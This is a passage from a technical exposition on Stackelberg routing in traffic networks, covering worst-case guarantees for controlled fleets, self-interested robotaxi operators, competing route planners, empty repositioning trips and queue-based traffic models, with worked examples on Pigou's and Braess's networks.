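On a series-parallel network with one origin and one destination, Swamy proves that largest-latency-first leaves a ratio of at most 1 + 1/α, again for any functions. The proof follows the same lines, and private drivers still need at most L, but a controlled vehicle's route can now include both roads that private drivers use and roads that they don't. The shared roads on a route may be slower than at the optimum, but together they take at most L, because on these networks some private driver's route always includes all of them. This adds at most αL to the controlled vehicles' combined time. Since αL is at most C(o), it adds at most 1 to the ratio.

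For networks of any shape, with any number of origins and destinations, the best-known guarantees are for SCALE. Karakostas and Kolliopoulos (2009), in *Stackelberg Strategies for Selfish Routing in General Multicommodity Networks*, showed that with linear functions its worst ratio falls steadily from 4/3 to 1 as α rises from 0 to 1. With s = √(1 − α), their limit is

(1 + s)² / (1 + 2s)

Bonifaci and colleagues found a simpler proof, showed that some networks reach the limit for infinitely many values of α, and extended the method to polynomials. The table compares these limits with the ratio achieved by the best possible strategy on Braess's network, (4 − 2α + α²)/3. No strategy can guarantee a lower ratio for all networks with linear functions.

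| Controlled share | Largest-latency-first, parallel roads, linear | SCALE, any network, linear | SCALE, any network, Bureau's function | Best strategy on Braess's network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 2.15 | 1.33 |
| 0.1 | 1.29 | 1.31 | 2.07 | 1.27 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.29 | 1.98 | 1.21 |
| 0.5 | 1.14 | 1.21 | 1.70 | 1.08 |
| 0.8 | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.36 | 1.01 |

Controlling a small share of the traffic improves the guarantee very little. For an operator with a tenth of the traffic, the SCALE limit for linear functions falls only from 1.33 to 1.31.

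Bonifaci and colleagues also conclude that, with linear functions, SCALE never leaves total travel time more than 12 per cent above what the best strategy would achieve, but this fails at least when there are several trips and the operator can choose its drivers. They divide the SCALE limit by the best ratio on Braess's network, and on other networks the best strategy can come much closer to the optimum. Suppose that one unit of traffic uses Pigou's pair, and four more units travel elsewhere on a road that takes almost no time. An operator with a tenth of all traffic controls half a unit. If it chooses drivers who use Pigou's pair, it can send them all down the wide road and reach the optimum, 0.75. SCALE takes a tenth of each group and sends only 0.05 down the wide road, which gives 0.9525, or 27 per cent more.

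Tolls can replace or support an operator. Karakostas and Kolliopoulos show that if at least a share α of drivers pay tolls and the rest evade them, suitable tolls lead the payers to reproduce SCALE without anyone assigning routes. Swamy shows that combining tolls with largest-latency-first can produce the exact optimum without any private driver paying a toll worth more than 1/α times the average journey time at the optimum. With tolls alone, a driver's toll can be arbitrarily large compared with the journey time.

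### Networks where no strategy is enough

The 1/α limit applies to parallel roads. Roughgarden listed as an open problem whether some strategy could guarantee a similar limit on every network, whatever the travel-time functions. Bonifaci and colleagues proved that no strategy can. For any α below 1 and any factor, however large, there is a network on which every strategy leaves total travel time above the optimum by at least that factor.

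Slightly simplified, their network is a main road that passes through k neighbourhoods in turn. Long-distance drivers must travel its whole length. The residents of each neighbourhood make a short trip, either by a side street that always takes 1 unit of time or by joining the main road for one section. A section takes no time when only long-distance traffic uses it. It slows as residents join, and takes 1 unit when all of that neighbourhood's residents are on it.

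For all but the smallest k, residents use the side streets at the optimum and long-distance drivers lose no time. Private residents take the main road instead, because it is faster than the side street until the last of them has joined it. None of them loses by joining, but together they delay the long-distance drivers in each of the k sections.

An operator could prevent this by controlling every resident, so Bonifaci and colleagues choose the demand to make that impossible. Residents make up (1 + α)/2 of the traffic, which is always more than the operator's share, α. At α = 0.5, three quarters of the traffic is residents and one quarter is long-distance. Even if the operator sends all its vehicles down the side streets, it removes only two thirds of the residents from the main road. The sections then take 1/3 on average, and a long-distance trip takes k/3.

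The optimal total travel time stays at 0.75 however many neighbourhoods there are. With 90 neighbourhoods, a long-distance trip has a travel time of 30 instead of zero, and the total is about 11 times the optimum. With 900, the total is about 100 times the optimum. If the operator controls more of the traffic, this ratio grows more slowly, but it still grows as neighbourhoods are added. An operator controlling 99 per cent of the traffic would keep it below 2 until there were about 40,000 neighbourhoods.

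This version has many origins and destinations, but the result also holds when everyone makes the same trip. Bonifaci and colleagues add a common origin and destination and connect them to the original ones by roads that take no time up to a certain flow and then become extremely slow. These roads force the traffic to divide in roughly the same proportions as before.

The shape of the network matters much more with an operator than without one. Without an operator, the price of anarchy for a given class of latency functions is the same on two parallel roads as on the most complicated network. When an operator controls a fraction α of the traffic and the latency functions are arbitrary, the worst ratio is 1/α on parallel roads and unbounded on general networks.

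A similar contrast holds for altruism. Bonifaci and colleagues cite a result by Chen and Kempe for drivers who all give some weight to the average travel time and the rest to their own. If everyone gives the average a weight of one tenth, the ratio is at most 10 on any network, under a mild condition on the travel-time functions. But if a fixed share of drivers, however small, is completely selfish, the ratio has no upper limit, even when all the others consider only the average travel time.

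### Limits that depend on size or demand

Bonifaci and colleagues also prove two positive results. The construction needs more and more neighbourhoods to push the ratio up, and they show that this is unavoidable. On a network with n junctions, m links and a single trip, largest-latency-first leaves a ratio of at most

(n − 1)(m + 1/α)

The factor n − 1 comes from an earlier theorem of Roughgarden's. When drivers choose their own routes, the longest journey is at most n − 1 times as long as it would be if traffic were routed to make the longest journey as short as possible. The ratio is therefore always limited in a small network, but the limit is too large to be useful. For a single trip across the Sioux Falls test network, which has 24 junctions and 76 links, it is about 1,800 at α = 0.5. With many trips, the limit grows exponentially with the size of the network.

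The other result extends Roughgarden and Tardos's comparison with doubled traffic. Without an operator, total travel time is at most the optimal total for twice as many vehicles. With an operator, it is at most the optimal total for r = 1 + √(1 − α) times as many. The operator achieves this with a variant of SCALE. It computes the optimal flow for r times the real demand, then multiplies it by α/r so that it uses exactly the vehicles it has.

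The proof takes two steps. Let o now be the optimal flow on a road for the larger demand, so that g = (α/r) · o. Private drivers could copy the controlled vehicles' pattern, scaled to their own numbers, and by the variational inequality this would not save them time. Their combined time is therefore at most (1 − α)/α times that of the controlled vehicles, which makes the total for everyone at most 1/α times it:

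C(f) ≤ (1/α) Σ g · t(f) = (1/r) Σ o · t(f)

The next step compares f with o on each road. If f is at least o, then o · t(f) is at most f · t(f). If f is smaller, then t(f) is at most t(o), and o is at most f + (o − g), since f includes g. In both cases

o · t(f) ≤ f · t(f) + (1 − α/r) · o · t(o)

Summing over all roads and combining the two steps gives (r − 1) · C(f) ≤ (1 − α/r) · C(o). When r = 1 + √(1 − α), the two factors are equal, so C(f) is at most C(o).

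At α = 0.1 the factor is 1.95, at α = 0.5 it is 1.71, and the operator needs three quarters of the traffic to bring it down to 1.5. On data links with travel time 1/(u − x), where u is the capacity, a network manager who controls half the traffic, uses SCALE and adds 71 per cent to every link's capacity does at least as well as perfect routing on the old links. A manager who controls no traffic would have to double the capacity for the same guarantee.

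### From worst cases to a real city

The ratio cannot be unlimited in a city whose roads follow the Bureau's function, because selfish routing can cause a ratio of at most 2.15 there. The networks with an unlimited ratio need roads that slow down very sharply past a threshold. With 90 neighbourhoods and α = 0.5, about 3 per cent more traffic must be enough to make a free-flowing section of the main road as slow as the side street. With 900 neighbourhoods, 0.3 per cent must be enough.

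The mechanism is more realistic than the numbers. Drivers who use an urban expressway to travel just one exit save a few minutes but slow everyone driving its whole length. An operator that controls mostly long-distance vehicles can do little about this if those vehicles have no other route.

The positive guarantees are just as uninformative about an ordinary city. On the six test networks that Sharon and colleagues studied, optimal routing saves between 1.8 and 5.1 per cent, so the ratio is at most 1.054 even without an operator, and SCALE's guarantee that it will stay below 2.07 adds nothing. A limit on the ratio also does not guarantee any improvement. When largest-latency-first routes half the traffic on roads A and B, the ratio is 1.02, well within the limit of 1.14, but it is also 1.02 without the strategy.

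A planner with a traffic model of the city can simulate both strategies and compare total travel times instead of relying on worst-case guarantees. The comparison will be only as good as the model's demand table and travel-time functions. Both strategies start from a computed optimum, so if the model gets that optimum wrong, the operator will send vehicles down slow roads for no benefit.

### Methods for real networks

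Largest-latency-first has a commercial drawback, since it gives the operator's own vehicles the worst routes. *Weighted Stackelberg Algorithms for Road Traffic Optimization* (Chandrashekharapuram, Fawcett and Sinop, 2021), a paper from Google, studies a navigation platform that is meant to reduce congestion for everybody but would lose its users if it regularly gave them slower routes. The paper's solution is for the platform to minimise its users' total travel time plus everyone else's total multiplied by a weight less than one.

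Pigou's pair of roads shows the effect of the weight. Suppose the platform routes half the traffic. With a weight of one, it sends all its users down the wide road. They take 1 each, other drivers take 0.5, and the total is 0.75. With a weight of one half, the best choice is to send three quarters of the users down the wide road and the rest down the narrow one. Users then take 0.91 on average, other drivers take 0.63, and the total is 0.77. Compared with a weight of one, users' journeys are 9 per cent shorter and total travel time is 2 per cent higher, but both groups are still better off than without routing.

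Chandrashekharapuram and colleagues prove that their algorithms stay within a constant factor of the best weighted total in various settings. In simulations with real road maps, travel-time functions derived from data and realistic demand, both users and non-users gained. This result is more relevant to a platform than any guarantee for largest-latency-first, though a simulation cannot show whether users would accept the advice. Gollapudi, Kollias and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Optimality in Routing*, study the related problem of dividing routes fairly among a platform's users, and test their method on New York City's road network.

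Standard strategies also assume that the operator knows exactly which vehicles will follow its instructions. *TASR* (2024) instead assumes that each driver follows them with some probability. If a hundred drivers receive a recommendation and each accepts it with probability 0.6, the operator plans for about sixty on the recommended route and forty who choose for themselves. The paper's greedy algorithm computes one recommended route for each group of travellers, and the tests use road networks from Sioux Falls, Chicago and Sydney. *Congestion Mitigation in Vehicular Traffic Networks with Multiple Operational Modalities* (2026) extends Stackelberg routing to several types of vehicle, each with its own objective, on roads with the Bureau's function.

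An operator can also search for a good routing directly instead of deriving it from the optimum. Researchers write the leader's problem as a bilevel program, with the operator's choice on the upper level and the private drivers' equilibrium on the lower. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) uses this form for lane choice at a bottleneck, where centrally controlled automated vehicles lead and human drivers react to the vehicles around them. Improving the operator's choice requires knowing how a small change in it would affect the equilibrium and therefore total travel time.

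One way to estimate how the leader's settings affect the equilibrium is to differentiate through it. In 2021 Sakaue and Nakamura ran an equilibrium solver for a fixed number of steps and used the chain rule to trace the settings' effect through every step, as is done in training neural networks. The leader in their work sets tolls or similar parameters, not routes. The method assumes that the outcome changes smoothly with the settings, which is often false. *Zeroth-Order Stackelberg Control in Combinatorial Congestion Games* illustrates the problem with two parallel roads. The first has cost x when a share x of drivers uses it, and the second has a fixed cost θ that the leader sets. When θ is between 0 and 1, a share θ of drivers uses the first road. Above 1, everybody uses it and raising θ further has no effect, so the response has a kink at θ = 1 and no derivative there.

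The 2026 paper's own method needs no derivatives. In each round, it creates two versions of the leader's settings, one with all the settings shifted slightly in a random direction and the other with them shifted by the same amount in the opposite direction. It computes the drivers' equilibrium for each version with the Frank–Wolfe method, compares the total travel times, and moves the settings towards the better version by an amount that depends on how much better it is. On real transport networks, the method was as accurate as differentiating through the equilibrium, ran orders of magnitude faster and used much less memory.

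The paper proves that the method converges, but only to a point where small changes no longer give a clear improvement. That point may be far from the best choice, particularly when an operator uses such a search to choose routes, because private drivers can offset its changes. Suppose the operator has 55 per cent of the traffic on roads A and B and starts with its vehicles split evenly. Private drivers cancel every small change, so total travel time stays at exactly 1 and the search stops immediately. Total travel time starts to fall only when the operator has put more than 50 of its 55 per cent on A. Largest-latency-first puts all 55 on A and lowers the total to 0.983, so it would be a sensible starting point for the search.

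## An operator that minimises its own travel time

A robotaxi company has little reason to use strategies designed for the public good. It would more naturally choose the fleet optimum, the routing that minimises its own vehicles' total travel time.

Battifarano and Qian (2023), in *The Impact of Optimized Fleets in Transportation Networks*, argue that several existing businesses could plausibly want to minimise the total travel time of the vehicles they route. A ride-hailing company with a fixed number of drivers can serve more customers if trips are shorter. A navigation service might send some users a slower way to reduce the average travel time across all its users, because a regular user makes many different trips and would save time overall. Battifarano and Qian chose total travel time because it is perhaps the simplest such goal, though a real company would also care about fares, fuel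 and waiting customers.

### What the company counts

Let g be the flow of fleet vehicles on a road and f the total flow, including private drivers. One more fleet vehicle has a travel time of t(f) and slows each of the company's g vehicles already there by t′(f). The company's marginal cost is therefore

t(f) + g · t′(f)

At the fleet optimum, all the routes that the fleet uses for a trip have the same marginal cost to the company, and no other route has a lower one. A private driver counts only the travel time on each road, t(f), while an operator working for the public good also counts the delay that one more vehicle causes to others, f · t′(f). The company counts t(f) and the part of that delay that falls on its own vehicles. It therefore decides as a private driver would on a road with none of its other vehicles, and counts all the delay it causes on a road that it has to itself.

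The company and the private drivers respond to each other's route choices. At equilibrium, the company cannot shorten its total travel time given the private drivers' routes, and no private driver can find a faster route.

In Pigou's pair, where the wide road takes 1 and the narrow road takes x, suppose the company has a share α of the traffic and sends a flow of y down the wide road. Private drivers all take the narrow road, which then takes 1 − y and carries α − y fleet vehicles. The company's marginal costs on the two roads are equal when

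(1 − y) + (α − y) = 1

so y = α/2, and the company sends half its vehicles down the slow road:

| Fleet's share | Private drivers' time | Fleet's average time | Total travel time | Total with a public-minded operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.975 | 0.953 | 0.910 |
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.950 | 0.910 | 0.840 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.813 | 0.750 |
| 1 | – | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.750 |

Compared with the Wardrop equilibrium, where the travel time is 1, private drivers save twice as much time as the average fleet passenger. The company reduces total travel time only as much as a public-minded operator with half its share would. It stops sending vehicles to the wide road when the time another vehicle would lose there equals the time it would save the rest of the fleet, even though sending more would still help private drivers.

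### When private drivers cancel the fleet's choices

The travel time is 1/2 + a on road A and 2b on road B, where a and b are the shares of traffic on each road. Private drivers split so that both times equal 1. Because the times are equal, the company only has to consider the delay its vehicles cause each other. An extra vehicle delays each of the others twice as much on B as on A, so the company puts twice as many vehicles on A. If its fleet is 30 per cent of all traffic, the vehicles it puts on A are 20 per cent of all traffic and those on B are 10 per cent. Private drivers make up the rest, so each road still carries half the traffic.

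This continues until the fleet makes up three quarters of all traffic. At that point, two thirds of the fleet, or half of all traffic, is on A, and no private drivers are left there. For a public-minded operator, the threshold is half of all traffic. The company reaches the system optimum only when it controls every vehicle.

*On the impact of coordinated fleets size on traffic efficiency* (Toso, Parise and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this result for networks with one origin and one destination. If a fleet with a given share of the traffic uses only routes that private drivers also use, it has no effect on total travel time at that share or any smaller one.

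This is because if the fleet shrinks by the same proportion on every route, and the vehicles that leave it stay on their routes as private vehicles, the flow on each road is unchanged. Private drivers are therefore still on the fastest routes. The company's marginal cost on each route is now a weighted average of its old marginal cost and the travel time. The fleet's routes had the lowest of both, so they also have the lowest average, and the company has no reason to move its vehicles. In an example with three parallel roads, Toso and colleagues find that the fleet has no effect until it makes up about 25 per cent of the traffic.

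A slow third road lowers the threshold, but by less than it does for a public-minded operator. With road C, which takes 0.9 + 2c, the company would put half its vehicles on A and a quarter each on B and C. It therefore displaces the private drivers on C only when its share exceeds 15 per cent. A public-minded operator can put all its vehicles on C, so its threshold is 3.75 per cent.

For parallel roads, Toso and colleagues also prove that total travel time never rises as the fleet's share grows. Their conditions allow polynomial travel-time functions up to the third power. The Bureau of Public Roads function has a fourth power, and it violates one of the conditions when the fleet makes up more than two thirds of the traffic on a road. The proof does not cover that case, though the result may still hold.

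Offsetting also makes a fleet hard to notice. *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games* (2025) studies how to identify such fleets among human drivers. In Pigou's pair, counting the vehicles on each road would be enough, because only a coordinated fleet would use the slower road. On roads A and B, a fleet with less than three quarters of the traffic leaves the counts unchanged, so an observer would need to know which vehicles belong to the company.

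### Whether foresight helps the company

So far the company has treated private drivers' routes as given. It could instead act as a leader and predict how they will respond to its routing. This helps a public-minded operator, but on parallel roads it doesn't seem to help a selfish one at all.

If the fleet with 30 per cent of the traffic on roads A and B removes a tiny flow ε from A, a company without foresight expects its other vehicles on A, which make up 20 per cent of all traffic, to save ε each, or 0.2ε in total. A company with foresight knows that some private drivers will move from B to A until the travel time on both roads has fallen by 2ε/3. All 30 per cent then benefit, so the total saving is 0.3 × 2ε/3 = 0.2ε. The two calculations agree because the company has already balanced the delay among its own vehicles across the roads that private drivers use. The same reasoning applies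 to small changes on any set of parallel roads.

In *Analysis of Nash and Stackelberg Equilibria of Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Systems*, Paparella, Lucas and colleagues (2025) used the Sioux Falls network to test whether a robotaxi company benefits from anticipating how private drivers will respond to its routes. In their model, the company minimises the hours its vehicles spend on the road while private drivers settle into a Wardrop equilibrium. They first let the company and the private drivers respond to each other in turn until the traffic settled. They then used the BIG Hype algorithm, which estimates how a small change in the fleet's routes would alter the private drivers' equilibrium and adjusts the routes accordingly.

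Paparella and colleagues compared cases in which robotaxis served 10 or 90 per cent of trips and 10 or 90 per cent of customers were willing to share a ride. Foresight changed the fleet's vehicle-hours by at most 0.17 per cent. The researchers suggest that foresight may be of little use because leaving the fastest route is rarely worthwhile.

Their other explanation is that BIG Hype guarantees only a local optimum, where small changes bring no improvement, so a much better routing might exist elsewhere. The results give this some support, because the largest difference appears to be an increase in the fleet's hours. A leader with an exact solution could never do worse than it would without foresight, since it could commit to the same routes. The calculation for parallel roads makes a small benefit plausible, but the Sioux Falls result does not rule out a larger one.

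### Leading another company

Leadership is more valuable to an operator when the follower is another company. In *The Price of Selfish Stackelberg Leadership in a Network Game*, Goldberg and Polpinit (2007) give an example with two roads. The travel time on one road is x, the share of traffic using it, as in Pigou's pair, and the other road always takes 1.2. One company has 60 per cent of the traffic and its rival has 40 per cent.

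If they choose at the same time, the larger company puts two thirds of its vehicles on the narrow road and the rival puts all of its vehicles there. If the larger company moves first, it commits its whole fleet to the narrow road. The rival then moves a quarter of its vehicles to the wide road to spare the others some delay:

| Situation | Larger company's total time | Rival's total time | Everyone |
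|---|---|---|---|
| All drivers choose for themselves | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| Companies choose at the same time | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.88 |
| Larger company leads | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| System optimum | – | – | 0.84 |

The leader gains 0.02 and the rival loses 0.07. The tactic works only because the rival cares about the delay among its own vehicles. If private drivers made up the other 40 per cent, they would stay on the narrow road because it would take no longer than 1 even with all the traffic on it. The leader's total time would then be 0.60, so it would do better to keep a third of its vehicles on the wide road.

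Even with a selfish leader, total travel time is lower in this example than if everyone chose alone. Goldberg and Polpinit prove that for two companies on parallel roads with linear travel-time functions, letting one company choose first raises total travel time by at most 32 per cent compared with simultaneous choice. With only two roads, the maximum increase is the 5.7 per cent in the example. With a fourth-power function, they found an increase of 16.9 per cent.

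### Several companies at once

*Fighting for Routes* (2023) studies what happens when several route planners control all the traffic between them, with no private drivers. Each planner minimises the total travel time of its own vehicles. In Pigou's pair, n planners of equal size each put 1/(n + 1) of all traffic on the narrow road, and total travel time is:

| Number of planners | Flow on the narrow road | Total travel time |
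|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.750 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.778 |
| 3 | 0.750 | 0.813 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 0.917 |
| Very many | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Two or three large companies would therefore keep most of the benefit of central control. Three companies that each route a third of the traffic do as well as one company that routes half of it while private drivers make up the rest.

The result also depends on the companies' sizes. If one has 80 per cent of the traffic and the other 20 per cent, the small company puts all its vehicles on the narrow road and the large one splits its fleet evenly. Total travel time is 0.76, slightly less than with two equal companies. But trips take 0.6 with the small company and an average of 0.8 with the large one. If customers can switch, they will join the smaller company until the two are the same size, and total travel time will rise to 0.778.

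*Fighting for Routes* treats the figures for Pigou's pair as the worst possible for any network, which would limit the price of anarchy with two planners and linear functions to 1.037. The argument relies on a theorem that holds for drivers too small to affect travel times but not for large planners. If the wide road takes 1.5 instead of 1, two equal planners put all their vehicles on the narrow road, and the total travel time is 1. The optimum leaves a quarter of the traffic on the wide road, for a total of 0.9375, so the ratio is 1.067.

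The paper also tests planners that learn by trial and error, using reinforcement learning. One, two or three planners routed all the traffic on Braess's network for 100 rounds, with either linear or quadratic travel-time functions. Their total travel times came close to the theoretical predictions, so competing planners did not learn to cooperate. This suggests that better learning software would not by itself remove the conflict between companies, although the evidence comes from one small network and results averaged over three runs.

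Roberto Cominetti, José Correa and Nicolás Stier-Moses studied competition between companies more generally and proved limits on the inefficiency it can cause. According to Goldberg and Polpinit, the three found that competing companies, private drivers and a central planner all produce the same flows on parallel roads where travel time is proportional to traffic. But they also gave examples in which grouping drivers into companies makes congestion worse.

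### How coordination can increase congestion

Catoni and Pallottino described paradoxes of this kind in 1991. Goldberg and Polpinit attribute them to companies overusing the roads they share with others to relieve the roads that only they use.

Suppose two suburbs each send one unit of traffic into the city. Each suburb has its own road, which takes x when x units of traffic use it. Drivers from both suburbs can also use a shared motorway, where the travel time is half the total flow. If all drivers choose their own routes, half the traffic from each suburb takes the motorway and every trip takes 0.5. This split is also the system optimum.

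Now a company takes over all the trips from one suburb. On the suburb's own road, the company bears all the delay that its vehicles cause. On the motorway, part of the delay falls on drivers from the other suburb, so the company moves some vehicles there:

| Who coordinates | Average time, first suburb | Average time, second suburb | Total travel time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
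| A company in the first suburb | 0.481 | 0.529 | 1.010 |
| A separate company in each suburb | 0.510 | 0.510 | 1.020 |

Each suburb does better by coordinating, whatever the other does, but both are worse off when both coordinate than when neither does. A single company serving both suburbs would restore the optimum, so the problem is that traffic is divided between companies with different interests.

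A single fleet among private drivers can also raise total travel time. Battifarano and Qian show this with two roads. With x units of traffic on a road, a trip takes 50 + x on the first and 10x on the second. Thirteen units must use the first road and 2.75 must use the second. One more unit can use either. If it consists of private drivers, they all take the second road, where a trip takes 37.5, compared with 63 on the first.

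The fleet controls 1 of the 13 units of traffic on the first road, all 2.75 on the second, and 0.05 of the unit that can choose between them. Moving that 0.05 to the first road makes those trips much longer but shortens the trips of the many fleet vehicles on the second road. The added delay on the first road mostly affects private drivers, whose travel time the company ignores. The fleet's total travel time falls from 168.00 to 167.95, while the total for all vehicles rises from 959.63 to 959.70.

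That is an increase of less than a hundredth of one per cent, so the example shows that harm is possible but not that it is likely to be serious. Battifarano and Qian leave open how large the harm could be. The example does not contradict Toso and colleagues' result for parallel roads, which applies only when all traffic has the same origin and destination.

### Fleets on city networks

Battifarano and Qian also computed the smallest self-interested fleet that would produce the system optimum on two city networks. That fleet is 33 per cent of all vehicles in Sioux Falls and 83 per cent in Pittsburgh. Sharon and colleagues found that an operator working for the public good needs to control 13 per cent of vehicles in Sioux Falls.

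A selfish fleet can produce the optimum when the best routes for the company happen to be the best for all drivers combined. The company's marginal cost leaves out the delay its vehicles cause private drivers. If that delay is about the same on every route available for a trip, leaving it out doesn't change which route is best. This can happen where there are few private drivers, or where they are distributed so that the fleet delays them about equally on each route.

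The computed fleets are therefore very selective. In Pittsburgh, the fleet concentrates on highways and major arterial roads, and most origin-destination pairs have either only fleet vehicles or only private drivers. A real company's customers would not be so clearly separated from private drivers, so the company would probably need a larger share of traffic. A fleet's share is also a poor guide to its effect. Battifarano and Qian point out that the largest fleet that leaves the Wardrop equilibrium unchanged can be bigger than the smallest fleet that produces the optimum, because the two fleets can serve different trips.

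In *Integrated Balanced and Staggered Routing in Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Systems*, Coppola, Hiermann and colleagues (2025) report more encouraging results from lower Manhattan. They used taxi records to create about 6,000 trips within one hour on a network of 302 junctions and 734 road segments. The operator could choose among up to five routes for each trip and delay departures slightly. When it controlled every vehicle, it reduced total delay by about 23 per cent, compared with about 12 per cent from choosing routes alone.

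These percentages refer to delay, which made up only about 12 per cent of travel time in the simulation. The 23 per cent reduction therefore shortened the average trip by roughly 3 per cent.

Coppola and colleagues then gave the operator control of only some of the vehicles, chosen at random. They compared an operator that minimises everyone's travel time with one that minimises only its fleet's. Both reduced delay for fleet vehicles and other traffic at every fleet share tested. When the operator minimised everyone's travel time, most of the benefit came from controlling the first half of the vehicles, whereas the benefit grew more evenly with the fleet's share when it minimised only its fleet's.

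However, the other vehicles in the simulation keep their original routes and departure times, so they cannot offset the fleet's rerouting. On roads A and B, the same assumption would make even a tiny fleet look useful. The Manhattan results are best read as the effect of a fleet before private drivers adjust, and Coppola and colleagues leave that adjustment to future work.

### Empty vehicles

A private car usually stays where its driver parked it, but a robotaxi has to drive to its next passenger. If 100 passengers an hour travel from a suburb to the centre and only 40 travel back, 60 vehicles an hour must return to the suburb empty to keep the service running. These repositioning trips add traffic however well the company chooses its routes.

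Even a small number of empty vehicles can cancel the benefit of good routing. Suppose empty vehicles add 5 per cent to the traffic on roads A and B, and private drivers still use both roads. Both travel times then rise by 3.3 per cent, from 1 to 1.033. Without the empty vehicles, perfect routing of all the traffic would save only 2.1 per cent. The effect would be smaller if the empty vehicles mostly travelled against the rush-hour flow, on roads with spare capacity.

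Paparella and colleagues include repositioning in their Sioux Falls model by requiring as many robotaxis to leave each place as arrive there. More robotaxis did not always shorten the average trip, even though one company coordinated them all. Private drivers always had the quickest journeys. Shared rides reduced the fleet's hours on the road, and they worked better when more people used the service because the company could match passengers more easily.

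Battifarano and Qian's model leaves out empty trips to isolate the effect of route choice. They note that several empirical studies have found ride-hailing increases congestion, but that none of the causes those studies identify plausibly involves coordinated routing. A favourable result for a fleet's routing therefore does not show that the fleet reduces congestion overall.

In *Traffic Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Network with Capped Customer Waiting*, Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025) model competing companies, empty pickup trips and travellers who can choose to drive themselves together. They simulated four ride-hailing companies in Sioux Falls, each with automated and human-driven vehicles. Average travel time on the fastest routes was lowest when companies could automate about half their fleets, but the differences were small.

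They also varied a factor meant to represent how far automated vehicles carrying passengers may depart from the fastest route. In the model's equations, however, the factor multiplies the travel time of every route equally, so these vehicles still use the fastest routes. A higher factor only makes their trips count as longer, which raises fares that depend on time and leads some customers to drive themselves. As the factor increased, company profits rose and total vehicle-hours generally fell, but these results do not show that freer routing helps everybody. The fall in vehicle-hours probably comes from the empty pickup trips that customers who switched to driving no longer require.

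## Queues, departure times and vehicles that change road capacity

The basic model treats traffic as a steady flow in which every vehicle takes up the same amount of road. On real roads, queues form and clear, commuters choose when to leave, and automated vehicles may follow each other more closely than human drivers do. These differences affect what an operator can achieve.

### One flow, two travel times

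The flow on a road, in vehicles per hour, equals its density, in vehicles per kilometre, multiplied by the vehicles' average speed. Flow is low when the road is almost empty and also when it is jammed, because the vehicles barely move. The same flow can therefore occur with two very different travel times.

Take a direct road 10 kilometres long with a free speed of 60 kilometres an hour. It carries at most 1,800 vehicles an hour, at a density of 30 per kilometre. At higher densities the flow falls in a straight line, reaching zero when 150 vehicles stand bumper to bumper on each kilometre. Bıyık, Lazar and colleagues (2018), in *Altruistic Autonomy*, use a relationship of this shape, which gives:

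| Vehicles per hour | Time when moving freely (minutes) | Time when jammed (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 10 | 110 |
| 1,200 | 10 | 35 |
| 1,500 | 10 | 20 |
| 1,800 | 10 | 10 |

In *Stackelberg Routing on Parallel Networks With Horizontal Queues*, Krichene, Reilly and colleagues (2014) built a routing game on travel times like these. A horizontal queue is one that takes up road space. They found that a network can have several equilibria with different total travel times, which cannot happen in the basic model.

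Suppose that 3,000 vehicles an hour make the trip, and that drivers can also take a detour twice as long as the direct road but otherwise identical. In the best equilibrium, 1,500 vehicles an hour use the direct road, which is jammed, the other 1,500 use the detour, which flows freely, and every trip takes 20 minutes. In another equilibrium, both roads are jammed and every trip takes almost 28 minutes. At the system optimum, 1,800 vehicles an hour use the direct road without jamming it, 1,200 take the detour, and the average trip takes 14 minutes.

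### Non-compliant first

Krichene and colleagues' strategy for an operator starts with the drivers it does not control:

1. Leave out the controlled vehicles and find the best equilibrium for the private drivers alone.
2. Put the controlled vehicles in the remaining space on free-moving roads, filling the fastest of these first.

When the operator controls 40 per cent of the traffic, the remaining 1,800 private drivers an hour just fit on the direct road. The operator sends its own 1,200 vehicles along the detour and reaches the optimum. If it controls slightly less, too many private drivers take the direct road and a queue grows until that road also takes 20 minutes. The average trip then takes 20 minutes wherever the operator sends its vehicles. Total travel time therefore drops by 30 per cent at once when the operator's share reaches 40 per cent, whereas on roads A and B it fell gradually.

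Krichene and colleagues proved that the strategy is optimal on parallel roads, roughly as follows. Let L be the private drivers' travel time after the first step. Adding controlled vehicles cannot bring their travel time below L, because the private drivers would then have to fit on faster roads, and the first step would already have found that equilibrium. Any road that would take less than L when free must be jammed until it takes at least L, or private drivers would move to it. So no vehicle can travel in less than L. Only a limited number can travel in exactly L, because a jammed road carries fewer vehicles the longer it takes. The rest must use roads with longer free travel times. The strategy fills the available space in order of travel time, so no other routing has a lower total travel time.

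This assumes that private drivers settle into the best equilibrium open to them. With 40 per cent control, there is still an equilibrium with a jam on the direct road, in which 1,500 private drivers stay on that road and the other 300 join the controlled vehicles on the detour. The operator has no vehicles on the direct road to withdraw, so it cannot clear the jam by rerouting. Running a road at exactly its capacity is also risky. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* cites losses of 3 to 20 per cent in the throughput of motorway weaving sections once congestion sets in.

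### A rush hour with a beginning and an end

Both calculations so far describe traffic that has settled, but a rush hour may end before traffic settles. Models of flow over time track vehicles from minute to minute. In these models, each road has a fixed crossing time and a maximum rate at which vehicles can leave it. When vehicles reach the end of the road faster than they can leave, they queue and leave in the order they arrived.

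Suppose 50 vehicles set out every minute for an hour. The direct road takes 10 minutes and the detour 20, and each can pass 30 vehicles a minute. At first all private drivers take the direct road, and its queue grows by 20 vehicles a minute. After 15 minutes, the wait is 10 minutes, so both roads take 20 minutes. From then on, 30 vehicles a minute take the direct road and 20 the detour. A planner would have chosen this split from the start, but the queue remains. *Dynamic Atomic Congestion Games* (2016) shows that on parallel roads in general, the first drivers' choices delay everyone who comes later. But on some other networks, a queue at the start can lower long-run travel times.

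An operator can slow the growth of the queue by sending its vehicles along the detour from the first minute:

| Controlled share | Minutes until the roads are equally slow | Average trip (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 18.75 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 18.5 |
| 0.2 | 30 | 18.0 |
| 0.3 | 60 | 16.5 |
| 0.4 | never | 14.0 |

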